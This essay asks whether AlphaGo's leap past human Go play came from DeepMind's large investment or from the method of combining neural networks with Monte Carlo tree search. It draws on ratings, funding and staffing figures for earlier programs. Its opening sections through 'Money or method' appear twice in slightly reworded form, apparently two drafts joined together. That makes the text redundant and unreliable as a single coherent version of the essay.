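# Did Money or Method Make AlphaGo's Jump? Concentrated Investment and Algorithmic Breakthrough in Computer Go

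## What improved so fast in Go, and what are the two explanations?

Computer Go is the branch of artificial intelligence that develops programs to play the board game Go. The first such program dates from 1968. Programs improved slowly from beginner level, and by the summer of 2015 the best played like strong amateurs. In October 2015 AlphaGo, developed by Google-owned DeepMind, became the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Two years later its successors were far stronger than any human, and almost all of that last gain came from DeepMind.

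One explanation is that the jump came mostly from the scale of the effort, since DeepMind and Google put a large team and very large computers on a problem that a few academics and lone programmers had worked on before. The other is that combining deep neural networks with tree search was a technical breakthrough that would have sped up progress even on an ordinary budget.

### Why chess methods failed in Go

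In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, 19 lines by 19 in the full game. Stones never move, but a player who fills every empty point next to an opposing group captures it and takes it off the board. Whoever ends up with more of the board wins. Under Chinese rules, players score their stones plus the empty points they surround, and White gets a few extra points (7.5 in AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui) to make up for moving second.

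A classical chess program searches through its legal moves, the replies to them, and so on to some depth, then scores the positions it reaches with a formula called the evaluation function. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. Raising the first number to the power of the second gives a rough count of possible games: $35^{80} \approx 10^{124}$ for chess and $250^{150} \approx 10^{360}$ for Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives 200 moves per position and 250 per game for Go, which makes the gap even wider.

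Go's size only partly explains why it is hard for computers, since chess is also too large to search to the end. Chess programs can make a usable guess at who is ahead by adding up the pieces. Go stones are all alike, and whether a group is strong or doomed can depend on a fight many moves away. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *The Game Is Not over Yet*, call this positional judgement the toughest problem in the game. Programmers first tried to write human expertise in by hand. GnuGo, for instance, used a library of patterns, and its developers added a new one whenever they found a tactical mistake. Eventually the patterns interfered with each other unpredictably, and adding more could make the program weaker.

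### Dan, stones and Elo

Go players grade themselves in kyu, which count down to 1 as a player improves, and then in dan, which count up from 1 to about 7 for amateurs. One amateur grade equals about one handicap stone, so a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two free stones at the start should win about half the games. Professionals have their own dan grades from 1 to 9, which are much closer together, perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone apart. A program ranked amateur 6 dan is therefore much weaker than a 2 dan professional.

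Elo ratings turn results into numbers. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by $D$ points, then

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A player with a 230-point Elo lead is expected to win 79% of games, and a player with a 460-point lead 93%. Silver and colleagues treat 230 points as roughly one amateur dan on KGS, an online Go server where many programs earned their ranks. That conversion is approximate, and a jump can look larger in Elo than in handicap stones.

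### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Programmers got around the evaluation problem by having the program play a position out to the end many times and count the wins, instead of writing a function to judge who was ahead. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen compare this to having many pairs of human players of similar rank finish the game and recording who wins. The moves did not have to be good, since even random legal moves gave a useful estimate. Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter showed in 2003 that a program could find reasonable moves this way. Three years later, Rémi Coulom combined the random games, or playouts, with a search tree to create Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Coulom's Crazy Stone and Sylvain Gelly's MoGo were among the first programs to use it.

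Before each move, an MCTS program repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Select. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree of positions it has stored so far, choosing at each point the move with the best mix of past success and novelty.
2. Expand. When it reaches the edge of the stored tree, it adds a new position.
3. Simulate. From there it plays a fast game to the end, with random or nearly random moves, and scores the result.
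4. Update. It goes back up the path it took, adding one to the visit count of every position and recording the win or loss.

After a set number of search rounds, the program plays the move with the most visits. *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* (2026) gives 5,000 rounds per move as typical. Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of 2015, ran 100,000 per move.

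Most of the cleverness is in the select step. A common rule, UCB1, picks the move with the highest value of

$$\frac{w}{n} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $n$ is how often the program has tried the move, $w$ how many of those tries ended in a win, $N$ the number of visits to the position above, and $C$ a constant that sets how much to explore. Suppose $C = 1$ and the program has tried move A 90 times with 63 wins and move B 10 times with 4 wins. A scores 0.70 + 0.23 = 0.93, and B scores 0.40 + 0.68 = 1.08, so the next simulation goes to B despite its worse record. Three straight losses there would send the search back to A. The tree therefore grows lopsided, deep under promising moves and shallow elsewhere.

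This procedure converges on perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit, but with a finite number its play depends heavily on the playouts, which often misjudge a position. Even so, Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues wrote in *The grand challenge of computer Go* (2012) that MCTS programs were beginning to challenge top professionals. David Silver, a co-author, was later the first-named author of DeepMind's AlphaGo papers.

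AlphaGo kept the search tree and added deep neural networks, which are many-layered mathematical functions whose settings a computer adjusts using training examples. A policy network takes a board position and gives a probability to each possible next move. The select step favours moves with a high probability, so the search concentrates its simulations on a few plausible moves out of about 250.

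A value network estimates who will win from a given position. Its estimate can supplement or replace the playout in the simulate step, so the program no longer has to rely on a near-random game to judge a position.

AlphaGo Fan, the October 2015 version, gave equal weight to the value network and the playouts. It evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than IBM's Deep Blue did in its chess match with Garry Kasparov.

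### The programs and their results

The table lists the best-known programs before AlphaGo, then the four AlphaGo versions. The Elo figures come from tournaments that DeepMind ran at about five seconds a move. The 2016 paper gives the figures for Crazy Stone and Zen, and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) gives those for AlphaGo.

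| Date | Program | Rank or result | Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2012 | Crazy Stone | 5 dan amateur on KGS | – |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | 6 dan amateur on KGS | – |
| 2015 | Crazy Stone, Zen | 6 dan amateur on KGS | 1,929 and 1,888 |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui, European champion and 2 dan professional | 3,144 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | 3,739 |
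| January and May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | 60–0 online against top professionals, then 3–0 against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player | 4,858 |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | 5,185 |

The 5–0 score slightly overstates AlphaGo Fan's advantage over Fan Hui. He also played it five informal games at a faster pace and won two, so the program was clearly better than him but he could still beat it. Its margin over other programs was larger. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against them.

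The Elo ratings for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are based on games between programs, because no human is rated anywhere near 5,000. They fit the results of those games fairly well (AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over Master implies a score of 87%, and it scored 89%), but they are weaker evidence of how either program would do against people.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to 2017 and finds that programs took more than thirty years to get there from beginner level. The jump covers the last two years of that period. Its trend lead, meaning how many years it put AlphaGo ahead of the earlier rate of progress, has to be calculated separately.

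### Money or method

According to the investment explanation, AlphaGo jumped ahead because so little had been spent on Go before it. Earlier strong programs came from individuals and small groups working with a few machines, while DeepMind had about twenty people and, for its biggest matches, a computing cluster. On a neglected problem, a sum that is modest for a company of Google's size multiplies the total effort many times. The earlier trend reflected small budgets, so a program with a vastly larger one should have landed above it. This explanation doesn't require AlphaGo to contain a startling idea. Tree search, networks that predict expert moves and learning from self-play all existed already, and Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe the program as "a well-engineered blend of several ideas".

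Supporters of the breakthrough explanation reply that the combination did something its parts had not done separately. For decades, researchers had wanted a good way to evaluate Go positions, and AlphaGo had one. Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that its core conceptual advance was using neural networks to make the search tractable. The best numerical evidence for this view comes from later versions. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 while running on 4 of Google's specialised chips to its opponent's 48, and Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit the change of algorithm above all. However, that comparison covers only match compute, the computing power used during play, and excludes training compute, which is used beforehand to train the networks.

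The two explanations predict different results for a small team that adopts the new methods on ordinary hardware. If the breakthrough explanation is right, the team's program should far surpass others of its day, but if investment explains most of the jump, it should improve somewhat and stay near the old trend. A fair test requires a team from the same period. Jang says that a few thousand dollars of rented computing now does what once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars. But he had a decade of hardware improvements, published methods and AI help with the coding, so his project is weak evidence of what a small team could have done in 2015.

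The reverse test would be to run an old-style MCTS program on a very large computer. The investment explanation, at least in its simplest form, implies that the program would become nearly as strong as AlphaGo. The breakthrough explanation implies that it would improve a little and then level off, because extra playouts do not correct the errors that playouts share. I think leveling off would be weaker evidence against the investment explanation than it first seems, because money also pays for researchers, and a defender could argue that Google's money paid for the method.

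## What improved so fast in Go, and what are the two explanations?

Computer Go is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with programs that play the board game Go. The first such program dates from 1968. Programs improved slowly from beginner level over the following decades, and by the summer of 2015 the best played like strong amateurs. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat a professional on the full board without a handicap, which no program had done before. Two years later its successors were far stronger than any human, and almost all of that last gain came from DeepMind.

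People explain the jump in two ways. The first explanation is that most of the gain came from the scale of the effort, because DeepMind and Google put a large team and very large computers on a problem that a few academics and lone programmers had worked on before. The second is that combining deep neural networks with tree search was a technical breakthrough that would have sped up progress even on an ordinary budget.

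### Why chess methods failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, which is 19 lines by 19 on a full-size board. Stones never move once placed, but a player who fills every empty point next to an opposing group captures it and removes it from the board. The player who ends up with more of the board wins. Under Chinese rules, each player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the empty points they surround. White gets a few extra points (7.5 in AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui) to make up for moving second.

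A classical chess program tries its legal moves, the replies to them, and so on to some depth, then scores the positions it reaches with a formula called the evaluation function. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, lists chess at about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, and Go at about 250 and 150. Raising the number of legal moves to the power of the game's length gives a rough count of possible games: $35^{80} \approx 10^{124}$ for chess and $250^{150} \approx 10^{360}$ for Go. The book *Learning to Play* (2026) puts Go at 200 moves per position and 250 per game, which widens the gap further.

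Go's size is only part of the difficulty, since chess is also too large to search to the end. Chess programs can make a usable guess at who is ahead by adding up the pieces. But Go stones are all alike, and whether a group is strong or doomed can depend on a fight many moves away. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *The Game Is Not over Yet*, call this positional judgement the toughest problem in the game. Programmers first tried to encode human expertise by hand. GnuGo, for instance, used a library of patterns, and its developers added a new one whenever they found a tactical mistake. Eventually the patterns interfered with each other unpredictably, and adding more could make the program weaker.

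### Dan, stones and Elo

Go ranks start in kyu, which count down to 1 as a player improves, and continue in dan, which count up from 1 to about 7 for amateurs. One amateur grade is worth about one handicap stone, so a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two free stones at the start should win about half the games. Professionals have their own dan grades from 1 to 9, which are much closer together, perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone apart. A program with an amateur rank of 6 dan is therefore well short of a 2 dan professional.

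Elo ratings turn results into numbers. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by $D$ points, then

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 230 Elo points gives an expected win rate of 79%, and a lead of 460 gives 93%. Silver and colleagues treat 230 points as roughly one amateur dan on KGS, an online Go server that ranked many programs. The conversion is approximate, and a jump can look larger in Elo than in handicap stones.

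### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Programmers got around the evaluation problem by having the program play a position out to the end many times and count the wins, instead of writing a function to judge who was ahead. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen compare this to pairing off many human players by rank, letting them finish the game from that position, and recording who wins. Even random legal moves were enough for a useful estimate. Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter showed in 2003 that a program could find reasonable moves this way. In 2006, Rémi Coulom combined the random games, or playouts, with a search tree to create Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Coulom's Crazy Stone and Sylvain Gelly's MoGo were among the first programs to use it.

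Before each move, an MCTS program repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Select. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree of positions it has stored so far, choosing at each point the move with the best mix of past success and novelty.
2. Expand. When it reaches the edge of the stored tree, it adds a new position.
3. Simulate. From there it plays a fast game to the end, with random or nearly random moves, and scores the result.
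4. Update. It goes back up the path it took, adding one to the visit count of every position and recording the win or loss.

After a set number of rounds, the program plays the move with the most visits. *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* (2026) gives 5,000 rounds per move as typical. Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of 2015, ran 100,000.

Most of the cleverness is in the select step. A common rule, UCB1, picks the move with the highest value of

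$$\frac{w}{n} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $n$ is how often the program has tried the move, $w$ how many of those tries ended in a win, $N$ the number of visits to the position above, and $C$ a constant that sets how much to explore. Suppose $C = 1$ and the program has tried move A 90 times with 63 wins and move B 10 times with 4 wins. A scores 0.70 + 0.23 = 0.93, and B scores 0.40 + 0.68 = 1.08, so the next simulation goes to B despite its worse record. Three straight losses there would send the search back to A. The tree therefore grows lopsided, deep under promising moves and shallow elsewhere.

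This procedure converges on perfect play with unlimited simulations, but with a finite number the result depends heavily on the playouts, which often misjudge a position. Even so, *The grand challenge of computer Go* (Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues, 2012) reported that MCTS programs were beginning to challenge top professionals. David Silver, one of its co-authors, was later first author of DeepMind's AlphaGo papers.

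AlphaGo kept the tree and added deep neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many layers and with settings that a computer adjusts by training on examples. A policy network takes a board position and gives a probability to each possible next move. The select step then favours moves with a high probability, so the search concentrates its simulations on a few plausible moves out of about 250.

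A value network estimates who will win from a given position. The program can use that estimate alongside the playout in the simulate step or in place of it, so it no longer has to rely on a near-random game to judge the position.

AlphaGo Fan, the October 2015 version, gave the value network and the playouts equal weight. It evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its match against Fan Hui than IBM's Deep Blue did in its chess match against Garry Kasparov.

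### The programs and their results

The table lists the leading programs before AlphaGo, then the four AlphaGo versions. The Elo figures come from tournaments DeepMind ran at about five seconds a move. The 2016 paper gives the figures for Crazy Stone and Zen, and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) gives those for AlphaGo.

| Date | Program | Rank or result | Elo |
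| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2012 | Crazy Stone | 5 dan amateur on KGS | – |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | 6 dan amateur on KGS | – |
| 2015 | Crazy Stone, Zen | 6 dan amateur on KGS | 1,929 and 1,888 |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui, European champion and 2 dan professional | 3,144 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | 3,739 |
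| January and May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | 60–0 online against top professionals, then 3–0 against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player | 4,858 |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | 5,185 |

The 5–0 score slightly overstates how much better AlphaGo Fan was than Fan Hui, who also played it five informal games at a faster pace and won two. Its lead over other programs was much larger. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against them.

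No human has an Elo rating close to 5,000, so the ratings for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero at the top of the column are based on programs playing other programs. They fit those games fairly well. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master implies a score of 87%, and it scored 89%. But the ratings are weaker evidence of how either program would do against people.

The jump also followed decades of improvement. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to 2017 and finds that programs took more than thirty years to get there from beginner level. AlphaGo's trend lead, the number of years it was ahead of that earlier pace, requires a separate calculation.

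### Money or method

According to the investment explanation, AlphaGo jumped ahead because DeepMind put far more resources into Go than anyone had before. Earlier strong programs came from individuals and small groups with a few machines, while DeepMind had about twenty people and a large computing cluster. So little had been spent on Go that a sum modest for a company of Google's size multiplied the total effort many times over. The old trend came from programs with small budgets, so one with a vastly larger budget should have landed above it. This explanation also doesn't depend on AlphaGo containing a startling idea. Tree search, networks that predict expert moves and learning from self-play all existed already, and Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe the program as "a well-engineered blend of several ideas".

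Supporters of the breakthrough explanation can reply that the combination of methods did something the methods had not done separately. Researchers had wanted a good way to evaluate Go positions for decades, and AlphaGo had one. Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that its core conceptual advance was using neural networks to make the search tractable. Some of the strongest numerical evidence for this view comes from the later versions. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 while running on 4 of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48, and Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit the change of algorithm above all. But that comparison covers only match compute, the computing power a program uses while it plays, and leaves out training compute, which is used beforehand to train the networks.

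The two explanations predict different results for a small team that adopts the new methods on ordinary hardware. If the breakthrough explanation is right, the team's program should far surpass the older programs of its day. If investment caused most of the jump, the program should improve somewhat but stay near the old trend. The test is fair only if the team comes from the same period as AlphaGo. Jang says that a few thousand dollars of rented computing now does what once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars. But he had a decade of hardware improvements, published methods and AI help with the coding, so his project is poor evidence of what a small team could have managed in 2015.

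The reverse test would run an old-style MCTS program on a very large computer. The investment explanation, at least in its simplest form, implies that the program should close much of the gap in strength with AlphaGo. The breakthrough explanation implies that it should improve a little and then level off, because extra playouts do not correct the errors that playouts share. Leveling off would probably be weaker evidence against the investment explanation than it first seems, since money also pays for researchers, and a defender can say that Google's money bought the method.

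To estimate how much each explanation accounts for, one can plot playing strength against staff and computing power instead of against time. If AlphaGo falls near the trend line for earlier programs, investment explains most of the jump, and method may explain any strength above the line.

Both explanations can be partly true, and there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old method rates 1,900 on a small budget and 2,100 on a large one, while the new method rates 2,400 on a small budget and 3,100 on a large one. Of the total gain of 1,200 points, the larger budget contributes 200 if it is added before the new method and 700 if it is added after. A similar pattern is plausible for AlphaGo, because deep networks need a lot of computation to train and benefit from it in a way that playouts may not.

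The answer matters to people who argue about how suddenly AI might advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, holds that the gap between an average person and a genius is tiny on any objective scale, so AI could cross it very fast. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Slate Star Codex that he had once counted Go as support for this, because programs went from never having beaten a professional to beating Lee Sedol in about six months. He then contrasted this with Katja Grace's data, in which chess and Go programs spent decades within the human range, with AlphaGo as a big leap at the end.

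If AlphaGo's jump came from a sudden increase in spending on a neglected game, it is weak evidence about fields where companies already spend heavily, because no new budget could multiply the effort there by as much. If a new method explains the jump, heavy spending is less likely to prevent similar jumps, and one new idea could break the trend in a crowded field too. Even if investment is the explanation, a surprise is still possible in any important part of AI research that only a few people work on.

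## Who built Go programs before DeepMind, and with what means?

The investment explanation depends on the earlier effort on Go having been small, and few people did work on it. One programmer wrote Crazy Stone. Fuego, which was backed by a university and IBM, listed five people on its 2009 tournament team. By a rough estimate, all the leading programs together received 3 to 10 person-years of work in 2014. But Go had also attracted a million-dollar prize, government research money and supercomputer time, and these led to surprisingly little progress.

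### Six programs and the people who wrote them

The table covers six well-known programs of the Monte Carlo era. Most of the hardware details come from computer-go.info, where Nick Wedd kept a record of matches between people and programs. "Unknown" does not mean zero, especially for sales.

| Program | Main people | Pay and funding | Usual hardware | Sales and prizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
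| Crazy Stone | Rémi Coulom | University post in Lille when he began; pay for Go work unknown | 8-core PC in 2008, 24-core server in 2014 | Commercial product; income unknown |
| MoGo | Sylvain Gelly, Yizao Wang, Rémi Munos, Olivier Teytaud, Jean-Baptiste Hoock | Students and salaried researchers in France; budget unknown | 4 to 64 cores, or hundreds on borrowed supercomputers | No known sales; prizes unknown |
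| Zen | Yoji Ojima, with Hideki Kato | Unknown | 8-core Mac Pro in 2009, four PCs with 30 cores in 2014 | Commercial product; income unknown |
| Many Faces of Go | David Fotland | Unknown | 2 to 32 cores | Commercial product; income unknown |
| Fuego | Markus Enzenberger, Martin Müller, Broderick Arneson; Gerry Tesauro and Richard Segal at IBM | University and IBM researchers, with public grants; amounts unknown | 8 to 12 cores, and 64 to 256 for some events | Free; prizes unknown |
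| Pachi | Petr Baudiš, Jean-loup Gailly | Small university grant and donations; amounts unknown | University computers for testing; one PC or a cluster for play | Free; prizes unknown |

Fuego had the best institutional support of the six. In *Fuego*, Enzenberger and Müller (2009) thank three funders: the US military's research agency DARPA, the Canadian science council NSERC, and the Alberta research fund iCORE. They also name eight contributors at the University of Alberta, including David Silver, who later worked at DeepMind. The Go effort was smaller than that list suggests, because the same code also supported programs for Hex, Amazons and other games.

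The team for a single tournament is a better guide. *Fuego at the Computer Olympiad in Pamplona 2009* (Müller, 2009) lists Enzenberger as lead programmer, Müller as team leader, programmer and author of the opening book, and Arneson as a third programmer. Tesauro and Segal wrote the part that let Fuego run across several machines, and IBM provided eight 8-core computers. Fuego came second on the full board, losing both its games against Zen, which had one main programmer.

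Ojima wrote Zen under the pseudonym Yamato, and Kato worked with him on a version for clusters. By late 2012 Zen ran on what computer-go.info calls a home-made network of 30 cores. It still used 30 cores in January 2014, when it won all eight of its games in the *Ninety-ninth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2014).

Pachi began as the project of one student, Baudiš. In his master's thesis at Charles University in Prague, *MCTS with Information Sharing* (2011), he describes himself as the principal developer and Gailly as an important contributor who wrote the support for distributed computing. A university grant paid for part of the work. The program had about 17,000 lines of code. Baudiš thought only a few proprietary programs could beat it. The Pachi website asked for donations so that he could spend more time on the program and less on unrelated paid work.

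Newcomers could also catch up quickly. In 2015 a student named Yuki Kobayashi won the small-board section of a Japanese tournament with his program Ray. According to computer-go.info, he had started writing Go programs only the year before. The small board is an easier problem, and Kobayashi could read a decade of published work, but his win still suggests that the leaders had no large store of accumulated effort that a newcomer had to match.

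Coulom, Ojima and Fotland all sold their programs commercially. Japan was an important market, where Zen was sold as Tencho no Igo and Crazy Stone as Saikyo no Igo. Without sales figures, it is hard to say how much they earned. The income might well have supported one programmer working full-time, but nothing about the size of the teams or their hardware suggests that it paid for a laboratory.

### Why testing was slow

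Small budgets also limited how quickly programmers could find out what worked. Most changes to an MCTS program make it only slightly stronger or weaker, and Go results are noisy. After $n$ games between evenly matched programs, the 95% margin of error on the win rate is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

With 1,000 games the margin is about 3 percentage points, or 22 Elo points. Halving it takes 4,000 games.

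Baudiš calculated that if a game takes ten minutes, one processor thread can play 144 games a day, and a machine with eight threads can play 1,152. A 4,000-game test takes three and a half days on that machine, and comparing five versions of a program takes over two weeks. A thousand such machines could finish the same comparison in about half an hour. Money could thus have made Go programs stronger even if the extra machines were never used in a match, because programmers could have tested many more ideas.

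At least one small team had access to more hardware. In *Pachi*, Baudiš and Gailly (2011) report experiments on up to 128 machines with 16 threads each, although it is unclear who owned them. Their results also suggest that easy improvements remained five years into the Monte Carlo era. Better rules for dividing up thinking time gained Pachi, one of the strongest programs, 80 Elo points, or a third of an amateur dan. They called this low-hanging fruit and saw room for further gains.

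Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote in *Go-bot, Go* (2014) that progress had been dramatic after researchers first applied Monte Carlo methods to Go, but had slowed over the past few years. A handful of people may have run out of time and computers, or the method may have been nearing its limits, and the slowdown alone doesn't show which.

### A million-dollar prize that nobody won

Go had once offered much more money than this. From 1985 to 2000 Taiwan's Ing Foundation sponsored a yearly computer Go tournament, and in the later years first place was worth 200,000 Taiwanese dollars (about US$7,000). The winning program then played a set of trainee professionals, usually in their early teens and about as strong as a European amateur 6 dan, for a further prize. Each of these challenge prizes could be won only once, after which the handicap shrank and the prize grew. Here are some of the steps,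 as computer-go.info gives them:

| Handicap | Wins needed | Prize in Taiwanese dollars | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 stones | 2 of 3 | 100,000 | Goliath, 1991 |
| 15 stones | 2 of 3 | 150,000 | HandTalk, 1995 |
| 13 stones | 2 of 3 | 200,000 | HandTalk, 1995 |
| 11 stones | 2 of 3 | 250,000 | HandTalk, 1997 |
| 9 stones | 2 of 3 | 400,000 | No winner |
| 4 stones | 2 of 3 | 2,000,000 | No winner |
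| None | 4 of 7 | 40,000,000 | No winner |

The top prize was worth roughly US$1.3 million at the exchange rate of 2000. Programs won only 700,000 Taiwanese dollars of the challenge money, about US$25,000, and 80.5 million Taiwanese dollars went unclaimed. Programs playing with a nine-stone handicap lost every challenge game in 1998, 1999 and 2000. The foundation's tournament and the prize both ended in 2000.

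The prize is only weak evidence against the investment explanation, even though it was large and nobody came close to winning it in fifteen years, because it did not fund the work needed to win it. A programmer would have had to pay for years of work in advance, with no visible route from losing at nine stones to winning without a handicap, so the top prize probably had little effect on anyone's plans. The episode does show that the rewards on offer in the 1990s, together with the methods of the time, were not enough to produce a winning program.

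MCTS also arrived six years after the last Ing tournament. In 2008 the MCTS program Crazy Stone beat Kaori Aoba, a professional 4 dan, with eight handicap stones and then with seven. In 2012 Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a professional 9 dan, with five stones and then with four. These were single games and the Ing rules required two wins out of three, but the opponents were stronger than the trainees. If the prizes had still been on offer, MCTS programs could plausibly have claimed every one down to four stones, a total of about US$180,000.

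The prizes on record for the Monte Carlo era are much smaller. Eight programs entered the full-board event at the 2008 European Go Congress, and computer-go.info's *2008 European Go Congress Computer Go* (2008) puts the cash prizes for the whole competition at €300. In 2010, John Tromp, an amateur 2 dan, beat Many Faces of Go 4–0 in a match to settle a $1,000 bet about whether a program could beat him. He lost a rerun 3–1 to Zen in 2012. Some events had corporate sponsors, but the sponsors mostly gave programmers a public venue and strong opponents.

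### Government projects

Japan's government funded some Go research through its Fifth Generation project, a large effort begun in 1982 to build parallel computers for artificial intelligence. Researchers on the project wrote a Go program called Go Generation, partly to test the new hardware. The program was a side project, and it is unclear how much of the budget went to it. Neither of the programs that won Ing challenge prizes came from the Fifth Generation project.

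The US agency DARPA supported Fuego and also paid for what Enzenberger and Müller describe as a "Go seedling project" at the research institute SRI. The SRI team built on an early version of Fuego and looked for ways to learn new patterns from self-play. The amount is unknown, but DARPA generally uses "seedling" for small exploratory projects.

These projects are evidence that governments and companies did not ignore Go. They are weaker evidence of what a large, sustained investment would have achieved, because Go was usually a small part of a larger effort. The University of Alberta's *Software* page describes Fuego as a main focus of the university's games research from 2008 to 2018, but even Fuego was also a framework for other games.

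### Borrowed supercomputers

Academic teams could sometimes get very large computers for a match. In August 2008 MoGo, given a nine-stone handicap, beat Myungwan Kim, a professional 8 dan. It ran on borrowed hardware. *Re* (Cavalotti, 2008), a message to a mailing list about computing clusters, identified the machine as the Dutch supercomputer Huygens.

The size of the machine is uncertain. The mailing list discussion mentions 800 processors, while computer-go.info lists 800 nodes with 4 cores each, or 3,200 cores. But the site's 2009 entries list Huygens with 32 cores per node, so 800 cores in total seems more likely. MoGo's developers also used 640 cores of Huygens in Taiwan in 2009, and a version of the program ran on 512 cores of a Cray supercomputer in Finland in 2010.

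Nobody seems to have published a price for these loans, but we can estimate one. In September 2008 MoGo played Kim again on 800 cores, with 90 minutes of thinking time for each side. That comes to 1,200 core-hours, or 2,400 if the program also searched during Kim's turns. At an assumed 10 cents per core-hour, the game used computing worth between $120 and $240. Lending a supercomputer for an afternoon was therefore a small subsidy compared with a programmer's salary.

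The loans could also be unreliable. At a Paris tournament in March 2008, MoGo had a 256-core system for its three small-board games against Catalin Taranu, a professional 5 dan, but the system worked only during the game MoGo won. Such loans helped more with demonstrations than with the daily testing of changes.

Larger machines did not guarantee better results either. In the January 2014 tournament, DolBaram ran on a single desktop computer with four cores, by the organisers' count, and finished ahead of nomitan, which had 92. At the *Hundred and first KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2014), Fuego ran on 256 cores of a supercomputer and scored fewer championship points than Aya, which had six. Each event had only a few games and the programs differed in quality, so these results are weak evidence of how much any one program gained from extra match compute.

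### How much work went into Go around 2014?

No one counted the hours people spent on these programs, so any figure is an estimate. The estimate below covers the five programs that did best in January 2014 (Zen, Crazy Stone, DolBaram, nomitan and Aya) and the leading open-source programs, Fuego and Pachi. It leaves out MoGo and Many Faces of Go, which last appear in computer-go.info's match records in July 2013. The low and high columns are guesses at the person-years of work done in one year. The numbers of people for DolBaram and nomitan are also guesses.

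| Program | People | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zen | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Crazy Stone | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DolBaram | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| nomitan | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Aya | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Fuego | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Pachi | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 12 | 2.85 | 9.5 |

Zen and Crazy Stone get the highest minimum per person because they were commercial products and stayed at the top. Fuego's three people had other research to do, and Baudiš was asking for donations to free up his time, so their minimums are lower. The rounded totals are 3 to 10 person-years a year. Even if all twelve people had worked only on Go, the total would have been 12.

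A count of the whole field would be higher. computer-go.info lists 32 entrants for the March 2016 UEC Cup, a tournament in Tokyo, though that number may be larger than in a normal year because DeepMind had announced AlphaGo two months earlier. If 25 other programs each took between a tenth and three-tenths of one person's time in 2014, they would add 2.5 to 7.5 person-years, for a total of about 5 to 17. Much of that work probably did little to improve on the best programs, since many entrants were rebuilding techniques that the leaders already had.

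The most likely error in this estimate is uncounted labour. Students may have done a lot of work on nomitan or Fuego without appearing in a tournament report, and a publisher may have paid people to work on a commercial program. Doubling the high figure for the leading programs would allow for much of this and still give only about 20 person-years of work per year, spread over at least seven separate programs.

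### Comparison with Deep Blue

IBM's chess project is the obvious comparison, since a large company paid for it over many years. Feng-hsiung Hsu began designing chess chips as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. IBM hired him and his colleague Murray Campbell in 1989, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hsu, Campbell and Joseph Hoane were the main developers, with help from other engineers and chess experts. Assuming an average of three to six full-time people over those eight years, IBM put in about 24 to 48 person-years.

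Deep Blue did not obviously take more work than the leading Go programs. If those programs took 3 to 10 person-years of work in each of the nine years from 2006 to 2014, they took 27 to 90 in total. This range and the one for Deep Blue are both rough, and the Go figure assumes that 2014 was a typical year. Even so, Deep Blue was not built by a huge team, and Go had not been neglected.

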